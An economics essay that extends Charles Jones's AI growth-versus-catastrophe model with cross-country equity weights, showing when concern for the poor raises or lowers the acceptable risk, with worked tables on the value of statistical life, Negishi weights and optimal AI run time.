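# How the location of AI's economic gains determines whether equity weighting raises or lowers acceptable catastrophe risk

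## The trade-off between AI growth and catastrophe, and what equity weights do

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may greatly raise incomes, but it may also cause a global catastrophe, possibly including human extinction. Economists have built models that weigh the gains against the danger. The key figure in these models is the acceptable risk, or break-even risk, which is the highest probability of catastrophe at which AI's expected gains still cover its expected losses. Equity weighting, an older tool from cost-benefit analysis, multiplies each country's monetary gains and losses by an equity weight that is larger for poorer countries, so a dollar counts for more in Mozambique than in the United States.

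Concern for the world's poor can support accepting either more or less risk of an AI catastrophe. One person could argue that AI-driven growth justifies some danger because extra income matters most to people who have little. Another could argue that the acceptable risk should be lower because the poor would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, while most of the new income would go to rich countries. These two people need not disagree about ethics, since equity weights increase the value placed on both what the poor stand to gain and what they stand to lose. Which effect is bigger depends on who receives the gains.

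### A model with one population

The simplest model of the trade-off comes from *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. In a world of N people who all consume the same amount, c, society chooses only how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. Each year of use makes consumption grow at rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption per person has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the probability that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). For simplicity, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once in the model, and the survivors then enjoy the higher consumption forever.

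Consider one more year of AI. Its benefit is a rise in consumption of g, say 10%. Its cost is a probability δ of losing everything that life is worth. To compare them, Jones converts the value of life into units of consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u(c) is the wellbeing, or utility, that a person gets from a year at consumption c, with death set at zero, and u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from one more dollar. The ratio v is the value of a life-year measured in years of the person's own consumption. The expected cost of another year of AI is then δ × v, and the benefit is g. Population size and the discount rate multiply both sides equally, so they cancel. Society should keep the AI running as long as δv is below g, and stop when

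v = g/δ

A stopping point exists because v rises as people get richer. They have more to lose by dying, and each further percentage point of consumption benefits them at most as much as the last. By the same rule, the acceptable risk for a single year of AI is g/v.

Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States. A typical American estimate of the value of a life is around $10 million. Over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, that is $250,000 a year, or roughly six times a consumption level of $40,000. With g at 10%, the acceptable risk in the first year is 10%/6, or about 1.7%.

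How long the AI should run after that depends on how quickly v rises, which depends on the curvature of the utility function. Jones measures this curvature with a parameter γ. At γ = 1 the function is logarithmic, so each equal percentage rise in consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and v rises slowly. At γ = 2 wellbeing has an upper limit, and v rises linearly with consumption. The table gives Jones's results for g = 10% and a starting v of 6.

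| Curvature γ | Consumption when AI use stops, δ = 1% (today = 1) | Years of AI use, δ = 1% | Total extinction risk, δ = 1% | Years of AI use, δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 54.6 | 40 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% | 0 |

The first row can be checked by hand. With δ at 1%, g/δ is 10, so v has to rise from 6 to 10. Under log utility, v rises by one each time the natural logarithm of consumption does, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e^4, or about 55. That takes 40 years at 10% growth a year, and a 1% annual risk of extinction adds up to a one-in-three chance over that time. For comparison, US output per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. With γ = 2, v reaches 10 once consumption is only 57% higher, and the AI stops after four and a half years. With δ at 2%, g/δ is 5, which is already below 6, so the AI never starts, whatever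 the value of γ.

These results depend on uncertain assumptions. Jones calls the two values of δ "completely made up" and offers them as illustrations. The assumed growth of 10% a year is deliberately generous compared with the historical American rate of 2%. In a Stanford article about the work, SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones cautions that the results are neither predictions nor prescriptions. The value of v is also less certain than the table suggests. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, still values a life at $10 million but uses consumption of $56,000 per person, which would put v nearer 4.5. Rerunning the log-utility case with that figure reverses the result in the last column. At δ = 2%, society would run the AI for a little over five years and accept a total risk of about 10%.

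### A one-time gamble

AI catastrophe could also be a single throw of the dice. In Jones's second model, adopting the AI kills everyone at the outset with some probability, and otherwise consumption grows at 10% a year instead of 2%. The 2% is baseline growth, the growth that people would have without the AI, and it matters because it would deliver part of the prize anyway. If AI changes nothing except consumption, the acceptable one-time risk is 35% with near-log utility, 4.9% at γ = 2 and 1.9% at γ = 3. (The figures are much higher at γ = 2 or 3 if AI also lengthens lives.)

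Even infinite consumption justifies little risk when wellbeing has a ceiling. At γ = 2, a starting v of 6 puts today's wellbeing at 6 on a scale with a maximum of 7. Infinite consumption would add only one unit, and a gamble between 7 and 0 is better than a certain 6 only if the chance of 0 is below one in seven, about 14%. In Jones's calibration, baseline growth would have supplied half of the gain anyway, so the acceptable risk falls to about 7%. With log utility, wellbeing has no ceiling, so any risk short of certain death is acceptable in return for infinite consumption, an implication Jones finds unappealing.

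Estimates of the danger fall on both sides of these cutoffs. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Either risk would be acceptable under near-log utility. With a curvature of 2, both would be too high, though 5% only just. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a far more pessimistic example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the chance of irreversibly losing control of AI at 75% over an 18-month sprint. If losing control were as bad as extinction, survivors would need four times today's wellbeing for that gamble to break even. Starting from v = 6, consumption would have to rise about 66 million-fold under log utility, and no rise would be enough with a curvature of 2.

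A yes-or-no choice leaves out the option of making AI safer first. Jones acknowledges this and adds that it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling before doing the calculation. In one of Gan's scenarios, doing safety research before development cuts the 75% to 8%, at a cost of 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Jones also treats a one-in-ten chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, which many people would dispute. Counting extinction as worse would lower every cutoff above.

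### Weighting dollars by income

When incomes differ, analysts have to decide how to add up gains and losses across people. Conventional cost-benefit analysis adds up dollars regardless of who receives or loses them. The rationale for this unweighted test, known as the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, is that the winners from a policy could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024), writing about climate policy, object that such compensation rarely happens and that people's willingness to pay to avoid harm depends on what they can afford. In an unweighted analysis of catastrophe risk, if v were 6 for everyone, a life-year would count for $240,000 in a country with consumption of $40,000 per person and for $12,000 in a country with $2,000.

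Equity weights correct for this with a simple formula:

w = (reference income / income)^η

The exponent η represents inequality aversion and sets how fast the weight falls as income rises. Setting it to zero gives the unweighted test. Take two people, one with $100,000 a year and one with $50,000, and let the richer person's income be the reference. At η = 1, Prest and colleagues calculate that a dollar to the poorer person gets a weight of 2. Suppose a project gives the richer person $1,500 and costs the poorer one $1,000. The unweighted test shows a net gain of $500. The weighted test shows a loss of $500, since the poorer person's $1,000 counts as $2,000. If the reference is $50,000 instead, the poorer person's weight is 1, the richer person's is one-half, and the loss is $250. Changing the reference income changes the size of the result but not whether it is a gain or a loss.

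Prest and colleagues give 1 to 2 as the usual range for η. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British guide to appraising public spending, uses 1.3, which gives a group on half the national median income a weight of about 2.5. It requires analysts to show weighted and unweighted results side by side. American guidance from 2023 allowed weights with η = 1.4, but the White House budget office withdrew it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*.

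The usual justification for these weights is diminishing marginal utility, which means that an extra $1,000 does more for a poor household than for a rich one. Anthoff and Emmerling (2016), in *Inequality and the Social Cost of Carbon*, derive the formula from this idea. If everyone has the same utility function with curvature η, the wellbeing from one more dollar is proportional to income^(−η), and the equity weight is the ratio of that quantity between two people. The weight converts dollars into wellbeing, and everyone's wellbeing counts equally.

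Leaving out equity weights is therefore less neutral than it looks. Some climate models use Negishi weights to cancel the effect of diminishing marginal utility between regions. As *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) explains, critics object that this gives more weight to the wellbeing of people in rich countries than in poor ones.

Prioritarianism is the view that a gain in wellbeing matters more when it goes to someone worse off, even after accounting for the greater wellbeing the poor get from each dollar. Adler, Anthoff and colleagues (2017), in *Priority for the worse-off and the social cost of carbon*, separate these two effects by first converting consumption into wellbeing, with η as the curvature, and then applying a second function that gives extra weight to low levels of wellbeing. With their central settings, the $50,000 person's weight rises from 2 to about 2.3,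 while the weight of a person on $1,000 a year rises from 100 to more than 750.

In the diminishing-utility version, η equals Jones's γ because one utility function determines both how a person trades income against survival and how society trades one person's income against another's. But theory does not require attitudes to inequality between regions to match attitudes to inequality over time, as Anthoff and Emmerling argue, and British practice already separates them. The UK government's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* gives the curvature behind the official discount rate as 1, while the Treasury uses 1.3 for equity weights.

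### Who receives the growth

With η = 1, a 10% raise counts the same for everyone. The poorer person in the example gets $5,000 with a weight of 2, and the richer one gets $10,000 with a weight of 1. Percentage changes are therefore the natural way to measure incidence, which is how AI's gains are divided among countries. Catch-up means that incomes grow by a larger percentage in poor countries than in rich ones, and divergence means the reverse. Diffusion, the spread of a technology's use across countries, does not necessarily produce catch-up, because a country can use AI widely while most of the profits and productivity gains go elsewhere.

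None of this can appear in a model with one population. Jones remarks that people in the poorest countries might be more willing to gamble for higher living standards, but everyone in the model has the same g and δ, and the number of people cancels out of the answer. Equity weights would cancel too, since they would multiply the benefit and the cost by the same amount. They start to matter when at least two populations have different incomes, each with its own g and v, but face the same δ.

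## When weighting the poor raises acceptable risk and when it lowers it

Jones's stopping rule covers a single population, but simple algebra extends it to a world of rich and poor countries. The extension is an illustration with round numbers, not a forecast.

Country i has N_i people, each consuming c_i a year. One more year of AI raises their consumption by a proportion g_i and gives everyone on Earth the same probability δ of dying in a catastrophe. A life-year in the country is worth v_i years of local consumption, and the country's equity weight is w_i. Assume that the gains are too small to change v_i or w_i. (Large income changes and baseline growth complicate the answer.)

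### The rule for small gains

By Jones's rule, a country deciding alone would accept any risk up to g_i/v_i, which is its own limit.

For the world as a whole, the gains and losses have to be added up. The extra growth is worth N_i × c_i × g_i dollars a year to country i, and a catastrophe would cost it N_i × c_i × v_i dollars for each year of life lost. Multiplying both amounts by the equity weight and summing over countries gives the world's acceptable risk:

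δ* = Σ N_i w_i c_i g_i / Σ N_i w_i c_i v_i

The same expression can be written as an average of the countries' own limits:

δ* = Σ s_i × (g_i/v_i), where s_i = N_i w_i c_i v_i / Σ_j N_j w_j c_j v_j

Here s_i is country i's share of the weighted loss from a catastrophe. In the unweighted test, rich countries have large shares because their residents' lives are assigned high dollar values. Equity weights shift the shares towards poor countries without changing any country's own limit.

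With only two regions, poor (P) and rich (R), the direction of the effect follows at once. A larger share for the poor pulls the average towards the poor region's own limit, so equity weights raise the acceptable risk exactly when

g_P/v_P > g_R/v_R

and lower it when the inequality is reversed. Put another way, weighting raises the acceptable risk when the poor region's share of AI's dollar gains is bigger than its share of the dollar value of the lives at stake. Inequality aversion, η, does not appear in the condition. As long as the values of v stay fixed, a higher η moves the average further in the same direction.

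With many countries, the condition becomes a covariance:

weighted δ* − unweighted δ* = Cov(w_i, g_i/v_i) / mean(w_i)

In both the covariance and the mean, each country counts in proportion to its unweighted loss, N_i c_i v_i. Equity weights raise the acceptable risk if countries with high weights tend to have high limits of their own.

The reference income used in the weights multiplies the top and bottom of the first formula by the same number, so it cancels. *Equity Weighting and the Marginal Damage Costs of Climate Change* (Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol, 2007) makes the same point about carbon emissions. Its damage estimates differ by two orders of magnitude depending on the reference region, yet the same policies pass a cost-benefit test, provided that costs and benefits carry the same weights. Here, that means weighting the lives lost as well as the income gained.

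### A world with two regions

Suppose 15% of people are rich and consume 1 unit a year, while the other 85% consume 0.1. One unit can represent Jones's American consumption level of $40,000, so the poor consume $4,000. Under log utility, Jones's calibration gives v = 6 + ln(c), so v is 6 for the rich and 3.70 for the poor. With η = 1, a dollar to a poor person counts ten times as much as a dollar to a rich person. AI raises rich incomes by 10% a year, and its effect on poor incomes varies across the table.

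| Growth in the poor region | Poor region's own limit | World's acceptable annual risk, unweighted | World's acceptable annual risk, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.24% | 0.37% |
| 5% | 1.35% | 1.59% | 1.42% |
| 6.2% | 1.67% | 1.67% | 1.67% |
| 10% | 2.70% | 1.94% | 2.47% |
| 15% | 4.06% | 2.29% | 3.52% |

The rich region's own limit is 1.67% in every row. The poor region accounts for 26% of the loss from a catastrophe in the unweighted test and 78% in the weighted one, so the last column is always closer to the poor region's limit.

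At η = 1, the weight exactly offsets the difference in consumption, so the weighted acceptable risk is the average growth rate per person divided by the average v per person. If everyone's income grows by 10%, the acceptable risk is 10% divided by the average v of 4.04, or 2.47%.

Equity weighting can reverse the decision on whether a risk is acceptable. Jones uses danger levels of 1% and 2% a year. If the poor gain nothing, a 1% risk passes the unweighted test but fails the weighted one, so a person who cares more about the poor should be more cautious. If the poor see 10% growth, a 2% risk fails the unweighted test but passes the weighted one, so that person should be less cautious.

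The two tests agree when poor incomes grow by 6.2% a year, which is 62% of the rich rate. If poor incomes grow by 8% while rich incomes grow by 10%, the proportional gap between them widens, but equity weights still raise the acceptable risk. The weighted test is stricter only when poor incomes grow slowly enough, relative to rich incomes, to outweigh the poor's lower v.

Using the British Treasury's η of 1.3 would leave the threshold at 6.2% and spread the results further apart. The weighted figure would fall to 0.21% if the poor gained nothing and rise to 2.57% if they gained 10%.

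With more than two regions, however, the value of η can determine whether equity weighting raises or lowers acceptable risk. Suppose that 15% of people consume 1 unit, 65% consume 0.2 and 20% consume 0.05, and that AI raises their incomes by 10%, 15% and 0% respectively. The unweighted acceptable risk is 2.30%. With η = 1 it rises to 2.58%, mainly because the large middle group counts for more. With η = 2, keeping the same values of v, it falls to 1.85%, because the poorest group now has nearly half the total weight and gains nothing. Both values of η are within the usual range, so if AI helps middle-income countries but bypasses the poorest, people who agree on the facts and on the principle of equity weighting could still disagree about which way the weighting moves acceptable risk.

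### Would poor countries tolerate more risk?

Jones remarks that people in the poorest countries might gamble more readily. The SIEPR article explicitly conditions this on large improvements in living standards in poorer nations, which could make them more tolerant of AI's risks.

In the example, a poor region growing at 10% has its own risk limit of 2.70%, compared with 1.67% for the rich region. At a fiftieth of American consumption, roughly the level Jones gives for the least developed countries, v would be about 2.1 and the limit about 4.8%. But a region whose income does not grow has a limit of zero, however poor it is, because it gains nothing in return for the risk.

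Jones explains the greater tolerance by saying that "an extra thousand dollars is really valuable when you're poor". That is true, but equal dollar gains would be an extreme form of catch-up. An extra $1,000 is a 25% raise for someone consuming $4,000 and a 2.5% raise for someone consuming $40,000, so the highest risks they would accept would be 6.8% and 0.42%. If both get a 10% raise, the poor person tolerates more risk only because their v is lower.

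The remark also concerns a country's own choice, which needs no equity weights. The weights determine how much that country's limit counts in a single decision for the world.

### How the value of life moves the threshold

The 62% threshold depends on how v varies with income. In general, equity weights raise the acceptable risk when g_P/g_R is greater than v_P/v_R. If v is the same everywhere, the poor must grow faster than the rich for this to happen, so the threshold separates catch-up from divergence. If v is lower in poor countries, the poor can grow somewhat more slowly than the rich and equity weights will still raise the acceptable risk.

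Most of the evidence on v comes from studies of the value of a statistical life (VSL). Researchers find out how much people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death and divide that amount by the size of the reduction. If people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, the VSL is $10 million. Jones's v of 6 comes from a VSL of that size, spread over the remaining years of life.

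Both the VSL and income are lower in poor countries, so whether v is lower there depends on the income elasticity of the VSL, the percentage by which the VSL changes when income changes by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, the VSL is the same multiple of income everywhere, and v is also the same everywhere if people have similar numbers of years left to live. Anthoff and colleagues assume an elasticity of 1 when they value a life at 200 times local annual income. In poor countries, v is lower if the elasticity is above 1 and higher if it is below 1.

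The next table turns these possibilities into growth thresholds. Each is the growth a country needs, as a percentage of the American rate, for its own limit to match the American one. The table uses the 2015 American income of $57,900 per person, treats income as consumption and assumes equal remaining years of life.

| Income per person | Elasticity of 1 | Log utility, with v = 6 in the United States | Elasticity of 1.5 |
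|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100% | 32% | 13% |
| $5,000 | 100% | 59% | 29% |
| $10,000 | 100% | 71% | 42% |
| $25,000 | 100% | 86% | 66% |

When American incomes grow by 10%, raising the elasticity from 1 to 1.5 lowers the required growth in a country with an income of $5,000 per person from 10% to about 3%. Few other assumptions in the calculation affect the result as much.

### Evidence on the value of life across countries

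The clearest finding is that the VSL rises with national income. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has combined results from studies around the world. Its *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* reports a mean VSL of about $1 million in low- and middle-income countries, compared with $7.1 million to $8.5 million in OECD and high-income countries. Whether the VSL rises faster than income is much harder to establish.

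The usual elasticity is 1. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* uses it to adjust VSLs between countries, but suggests also trying 1.5 for low- and middle-income countries. Tanzania's VSL is about $240,000 with an elasticity of 1 and $127,000 with an elasticity of 1.5.

Even the default figures imply some fall in v, because the OECD uses different base values for richer and poorer groups of countries. A country with a GDP per person of $13,485 would get a VSL of $1.7 million if it counted as high-income and $1.1 million if it did not. Relative to income, the second figure is about 35% lower. That would put the growth threshold at roughly 65% of the rich rate, close to the log-utility result in the two-region example. But the OECD treats the jump at the boundary as a problem to smooth over, so the jump is weak evidence for any particular threshold.

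*Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) calculates the value of a statistical life (VSL) for 182 member states of the World Health Organization. With an elasticity of 1, the average VSL is 0.36 million international dollars in low-income countries and 10.29 million in high-income ones. (An international dollar buys about as much in any country as a US dollar buys in the United States.) Raising the elasticity to 1.5 for low-income countries cuts their average to 0.06 million. Because these figures are extrapolated from an American value, they show how sensitive the VSL is to the elasticity but do not test which elasticity is right.

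Direct evidence is scarce. For low- and lower-middle-income countries, Pega and colleagues count 17 studies with about 22,000 participants, covering only three low-income countries. In an earlier review, *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2019), Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe found 26 studies that met their criteria, from 15 countries, all middle- or high-income by then. Comparing the results with an American value gave elasticities from 1.1 to 2.6, with a mean of 1.5. They recommend 1.5 as the usual default for low- and middle-income countries, reasoning that poor people must spend more of their income on necessities.

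The mean elasticity of 1.5 partly reflects a prior judgement about what the answer should look like. Robinson and colleagues excluded studies whose VSL was implausibly high or low relative to national income, and they thought it very unlikely that the ratio of VSL to income in a much poorer country would exceed the American one. But an elasticity below 1 would produce a ratio above the American one, so once those studies were excluded, the remaining elasticities had to be above 1. The exclusions may well have removed bad data, and the review also dropped some very low values. The review found no clear relationship between the VSL and income across the studies.

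*The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) estimated this elasticity from surveys of what people would pay to reduce their risk of death. The average was 0.94 to 1.05, or 0.65 to 0.80 after controlling for other factors. When the elasticity was allowed to vary, it was about 0.55 in affluent countries and 1.0 in poorer ones. With an elasticity of 0.8 and a tenfold income gap, v would be higher for the poor, and their incomes would have to grow about 58% faster than those of the rich before equity weights raised the acceptable risk.

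On this evidence, a constant v is a reasonable starting point, though a lower v in poor countries is a serious possibility. The 62% threshold follows from assuming log utility and is not a measurement. Across a tenfold income gap, elasticities of 1.5 and 1 put the threshold at 32% and 100% of the rich rate. If growth in poor countries is far below that range, or above it, the direction of the effect is fairly secure. Within the range, the direction depends on the elasticity, which nobody has measured well.

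### Why stronger curvature breaks the example

The example uses log utility, the least cautious of the three cases in Jones's table. It cannot be repeated with a curvature of 2, because that calibration does not work for poor countries. To match the American value of 6, it sets v = 7c − 1. At a tenth of American consumption, v is −0.3, which would make a year of life worse than death. Extinction would then count as a benefit to the poor, and the rule for acceptable risk would make no sense.

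Jones's formula gives suspect values even for people well above extreme poverty. With American consumption at $40,000, v reaches zero at about $5,700, and it is below 1 for anyone consuming less than about $11,400. But v should be at least 1 because, as Jones notes, citing the economist Sherwin Rosen, people should be willing to give up at least a year's consumption for a year of life, since they cannot consume anything without being alive. Robinson and colleagues impose a similar minimum by never letting the VSL fall below 20 times annual income, assuming that an average adult has at least 20 years left. At a curvature of 3, v turns negative below about $11,000.

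This failure does not show that the true curvature is low, because Jones chose the constant in the utility function to fit the United States, and it may not fit a country with a tenth of the income. The rule for small gains needs only g and v for each country, not the utility function, so an analyst could take v from VSL studies and choose η separately. The difficulty returns with large gains, because the analyst then has to know how v changes as a country gets richer.

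### Giving every life the same value

When lives are valued by local income, one death in Ireland counts as much as 76 in Niger, according to a calculation cited in *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy* (Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters, 2026). Critics find this incompatible with the equal dignity of all people. One response is to assign the same monetary value to every death. *Health losses attributed to anthropogenic climate change* does this on equity grounds, applying an American value of a statistical life ($11.5 million) to every country in its main calculation.

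The sign rule no longer holds as stated if an analyst values every life-year at the American figure and weights the income gains but not the deaths. The reference income then multiplies only the benefits, so it no longer cancels. In the two-region example, with everyone growing at 10%, the unweighted acceptable risk is 0.39%. Weighting the gains raises it to 1.67% if the reference is rich-country income and lowers it to 0.17% if the reference is poor-country income. An arbitrary choice of units can therefore determine whether concern for the poor raises or lowers the acceptable risk.

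Applying equity weights to the deaths as well would restore the rule, but it would also, oddly, count a poor life ten times as much as a rich one. Using the same money value for every life also makes v ten times as high for the poor, at 60 years of their own consumption, so poor incomes would have to grow more than ten times as fast as rich ones for weighting to raise the acceptable risk.

A better way to treat lives equally is to let their dollar values vary and choose v so that the weighted values are equal. At η = 1, v is the same everywhere. A life-year in the poor region then has a tenth of the dollar value and ten times the weight. *The Aggregation of Climate Change Damages* (Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce, 1997) similarly concludes that a common value is compatible with a wide range of reasonable assumptions about wellbeing, but not all.

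Under log utility (η = 1), a poor person's life-year counts for 62% of a rich person's, because the model assigns less wellbeing to a year at lower consumption. Giving their life-years equal weight at η = 1 requires using the same v for both, which raises the threshold from 62% of the rich growth rate to 100%. Valuing poor people's lives equally therefore makes it harder for AI growth in poor countries to justify additional risk.

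### When AI makes poor countries poorer

AI could reduce the incomes of the poor rather than just raise them slowly, for instance by displacing workers while the profits go to owners elsewhere. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a paper about financial markets, treats displacement as a reason wealth might affect attitudes to AI, separate from differences in the value people place on their lives.

In the two-region example, a 1% annual fall in poor incomes lowers the acceptable risk from 1.24% to 1.17% without equity weights and from 0.37% to 0.16% with them. If poor incomes fall by 2% a year, the unweighted figure is still 1.10%, but the weighted losses of the poor exceed the weighted gains of the rich, so AI fails the weighted test even with no risk of catastrophe. AI starts to fail this test when poor incomes fall by about 1.8% a year. Without equity weights, poor incomes would have to fall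 by nearly 18% a year before losses exceeded gains.

Anthoff and colleagues found a similar reversal in one of their climate scenarios. Equity weighting turned the net benefit of an additional tonne of carbon into net damage. Relatively small losses in sub-Saharan Africa received a very high weight.

A defender of the unweighted test could reply that the rich would gain enough to compensate the poor. In the example with a 2% fall, about 11% of the rich region's gains would cover the poor region's losses. Zito Guerriero and colleagues describe the economist Amartya Sen's answer. If the winners pay compensation, everyone is better off and the unweighted test is redundant. If they do not, a policy can pass the test even though it harms some people to benefit others. The growth rates used to calculate acceptable risk should therefore include any payments that countries will actually make. Full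 compensation in this example would raise the weighted acceptable risk from zero to about 0.33%, still well below the unweighted 1.10%, because the poor would share the danger and gain no income from it.

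## How future incomes change the answer

The rule for small gains bases each country's equity weight on its current income and keeps it fixed. This introduces little error for one year of 10% growth. But the case for accepting a serious risk of catastrophe depends on much larger gains. In Jones's log-utility example, consumption ends up 55 times higher, by which point weights based on today's incomes are out of date. Large gains also raise the questions of how long to keep running the AI and how much of the growth would have happened without it.

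### Weights go out of date

Suppose a person in the poor region of the two-region example consumes $4,000 a year. With American consumption of $40,000 as the reference and η = 1, an extra dollar to this person has a weight of 10. If AI raises their consumption 20-fold, to $80,000, the last dollar of the increase should have a weight of one-half. An analyst who applies the original weight to the whole $76,000 increase values the last dollar as if the person still consumed $4,000.

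Under log utility, the true gain in wellbeing is the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption rises. The table compares it with the gain at fixed weights. Both are in years of the person's initial consumption, the same unit as v.

| Change in consumption | Change in wellbeing at today's weight | True change under log utility |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by half | −0.50 | −0.69 |
| Rises by 10% | 0.10 | 0.095 |
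| Doubles | 1 | 0.69 |
| Rises 20-fold | 19 | 3.0 |
| Rises 55-fold | 54 | 4.0 |

Fixed weights overstate the value of a doubling of income by 44% and that of a 20-fold rise more than sixfold. They overstate gains most when poorer countries catch up, because the people with the largest weights then get the largest proportional gains. They also understate the losses from AI that makes some countries much poorer. Weights based on final income overcorrect, giving the 20-fold rise a value of only 0.95.

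The error from using fixed weights grows with η. A 20-fold rise in income is worth about 3.0 at η = 1, about 2.0 at the British Treasury's η of 1.3, and 0.95 at η = 2, while the fixed-weight figure stays at 19.

Economists call a project non-marginal when it is big enough to cause this kind of error. In *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects*, Dietz and Hepburn (2013) define a non-marginal project as one for which the straight-line approximation behind ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails. That approximation values every dollar of a gain as much as the first. For modest gains under log utility, they show that this overstates the value by about half the proportional gain, so a 10% rise looks about 5% more valuable than it is. They propose calculating wellbeing with and without the project and taking the difference. This requires a forecast of consumption per person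 in both cases, which conventional appraisals often lack.

The correction can change a decision. Dietz and Hepburn test it on a plan to hold atmospheric carbon dioxide at 420 parts per million, using a standard climate-economy model. With η = 0.5, the conventional method misses about 30% of the plan's true value. With η = 1, two of the three conventional calculations imply rejecting the plan even though it raises welfare, but the net benefit is so small that Dietz and Hepburn advise limited confidence in its sign. They also test the correction on a hydroelectric dam in Laos whose construction cost about 10% of national consumption. For the dam, the conventional method gets the sign of the net benefit right at most values of η but wrong between 3 and 3.75.

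The conventional method undervalued the project in the climate case, whereas fixed weights overvalue a large rise in income from AI. The results differ because climate policy has early costs and late benefits, so the project also changes the rate at which the analyst should discount future dollars. No simple correction factor works for every case, so comparing wellbeing directly is safer.

### Separating distribution from diminishing returns

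Measuring gains in wellbeing instead of dollars makes two changes. A dollar to a poor person counts for more than a dollar to a rich one, and the later dollars of a large gain count for less than the earlier ones. Only the first change concerns distribution between people, so an analyst who makes both together can draw the wrong conclusion about equity.

Suppose AI either kills everyone at the outset or raises consumption in a single, permanent step, with no baseline growth. In the catch-up case, poor people's consumption rises 20-fold and rich people's doubles, which brings everyone to twice the American level. In the divergence case, poor people's consumption doubles and rich people's rises 20-fold. The acceptable risk is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the value of life today.

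| Method | Acceptable risk, catch-up | Acceptable risk, divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars, no equity weights | 59% | 71% |
| Dollars, equity weights fixed at today's income | 80% | 48% |
| Wellbeing, weighted by today's consumption | 23% | 30% |
| Wellbeing, everyone counted equally | 40% | 20% |

The last two rows treat large gains in the same way, so comparing them shows the effect of counting everyone equally. Doing so raises the acceptable risk from 23% to 40% under catch-up and lowers it from 30% to 20% under divergence, as the sign rule predicts. Between the first row and the last, the acceptable risk under catch-up falls from 59% to 40%, but this fall comes entirely from diminishing returns to large gains. It is not evidence that concern for the poor calls for caution even when the poor gain most.

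The third row uses Negishi weights, which multiply each person's wellbeing by a number inversely proportional to the value of one more dollar to that person. Under log utility, that number is the person's consumption, so a rich person's wellbeing counts ten times as much as a poor person's in the two-region example. This cancels the greater value of a dollar to the poor, so for small gains the result is the same as in the unweighted test. For large gains, Negishi weights still account for diminishing returns within each region, which makes them the right benchmark for isolating the effect of equity.

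The economist Takashi Negishi introduced the weights in 1960 to prove that maximising a suitably weighted sum of everyone's wellbeing leads to the same outcome as a competitive market. According to *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, climate modellers adopted the method partly because a model that counts everyone equally would recommend huge transfers from rich regions to poor ones, which the modellers considered politically unrealistic. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, objects that the weights "freeze the current distribution of income" between regions, and that they accept diminishing returns across time but suppress them across regions.

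One defence of the weights is that they only simulate a market and are not meant as ethical judgements. William Nordhaus, who developed one of the best-known models that uses them, has written that the maximisation has no compelling moral force if the starting distribution is unacceptable. This defence helps little in setting an acceptable risk of extinction, because there is no market in which the world's people trade that risk and whose outcome the weights could simulate. Accepting the risk on everyone's behalf therefore needs an ethical justification.

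Some climate models recalculate the weights in each period so that a dollar always counts the same in every region. If AI helped poor regions catch up, this would oddly make poor people's wellbeing count for more as they stopped being poor. The calculations here use fixed weights based on initial consumption, as in Negishi's original version.

### How long to run the AI

Under log utility, Jones's rule for how many years, T, to run the AI extends easily to many countries.

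A person in country i starts with wellbeing v_i and gains g_i for each year of AI use. If everyone's welfare counts equally, expected wellbeing per person is

e^(−δT) × (average v + average g × T)

where the averages are over people, not countries or dollars. As before, the AI should stop when one more year's gain, the average g, equals the expected loss, which is δ times the amount in brackets. Solving for T gives the best length of use:

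T* = 1/δ − (average v)/(average g)

If the result is negative, the AI should never start. With one population, v = 6, g = 10% and δ = 1%, the formula gives 100 − 60 = 40 years, which matches Jones's result. The formula for Negishi weights differs only in weighting both averages by initial consumption.

The next table applies the formula to the two-region world with δ at 1% a year and rich incomes growing at 10%. The total risk is the probability of a catastrophe at some point during the period of use.

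| Growth in the poor region | Years of use, Negishi weights | Total risk | Years of use, everyone counted equally | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.0 | 17% | 0 | 0% |
| 6.2% | 40.0 | 33% | 40.0 | 33% |
| 10% | 48.3 | 38% | 59.6 | 45% |
| 15% | 56.2 | 43% | 71.6 | 51% |

If only the rich gain, a society that counts everyone equally never uses the AI, while one that uses Negishi weights runs it for 19 years. At a catastrophe risk of 1% a year, the incomes of the poor have to grow by at least 3% a year before a society that counts everyone equally uses the AI. If everyone's income grows at 10% a year, that society runs the AI 11 years longer than one that uses Negishi weights, which raises the total risk from 38% to 45%.

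The crossover is at 6.2% again because average g divided by average v is the acceptable risk for a single year, δ*, from the rule for small gains. The formula can therefore be written as

T* = 1/δ − 1/δ*

Anything that raises the acceptable risk for one year also lengthens the best period of AI use. The sign rule still holds for large gains here because, under log utility, each year of steady growth adds the same amount of wellbeing as the year before.

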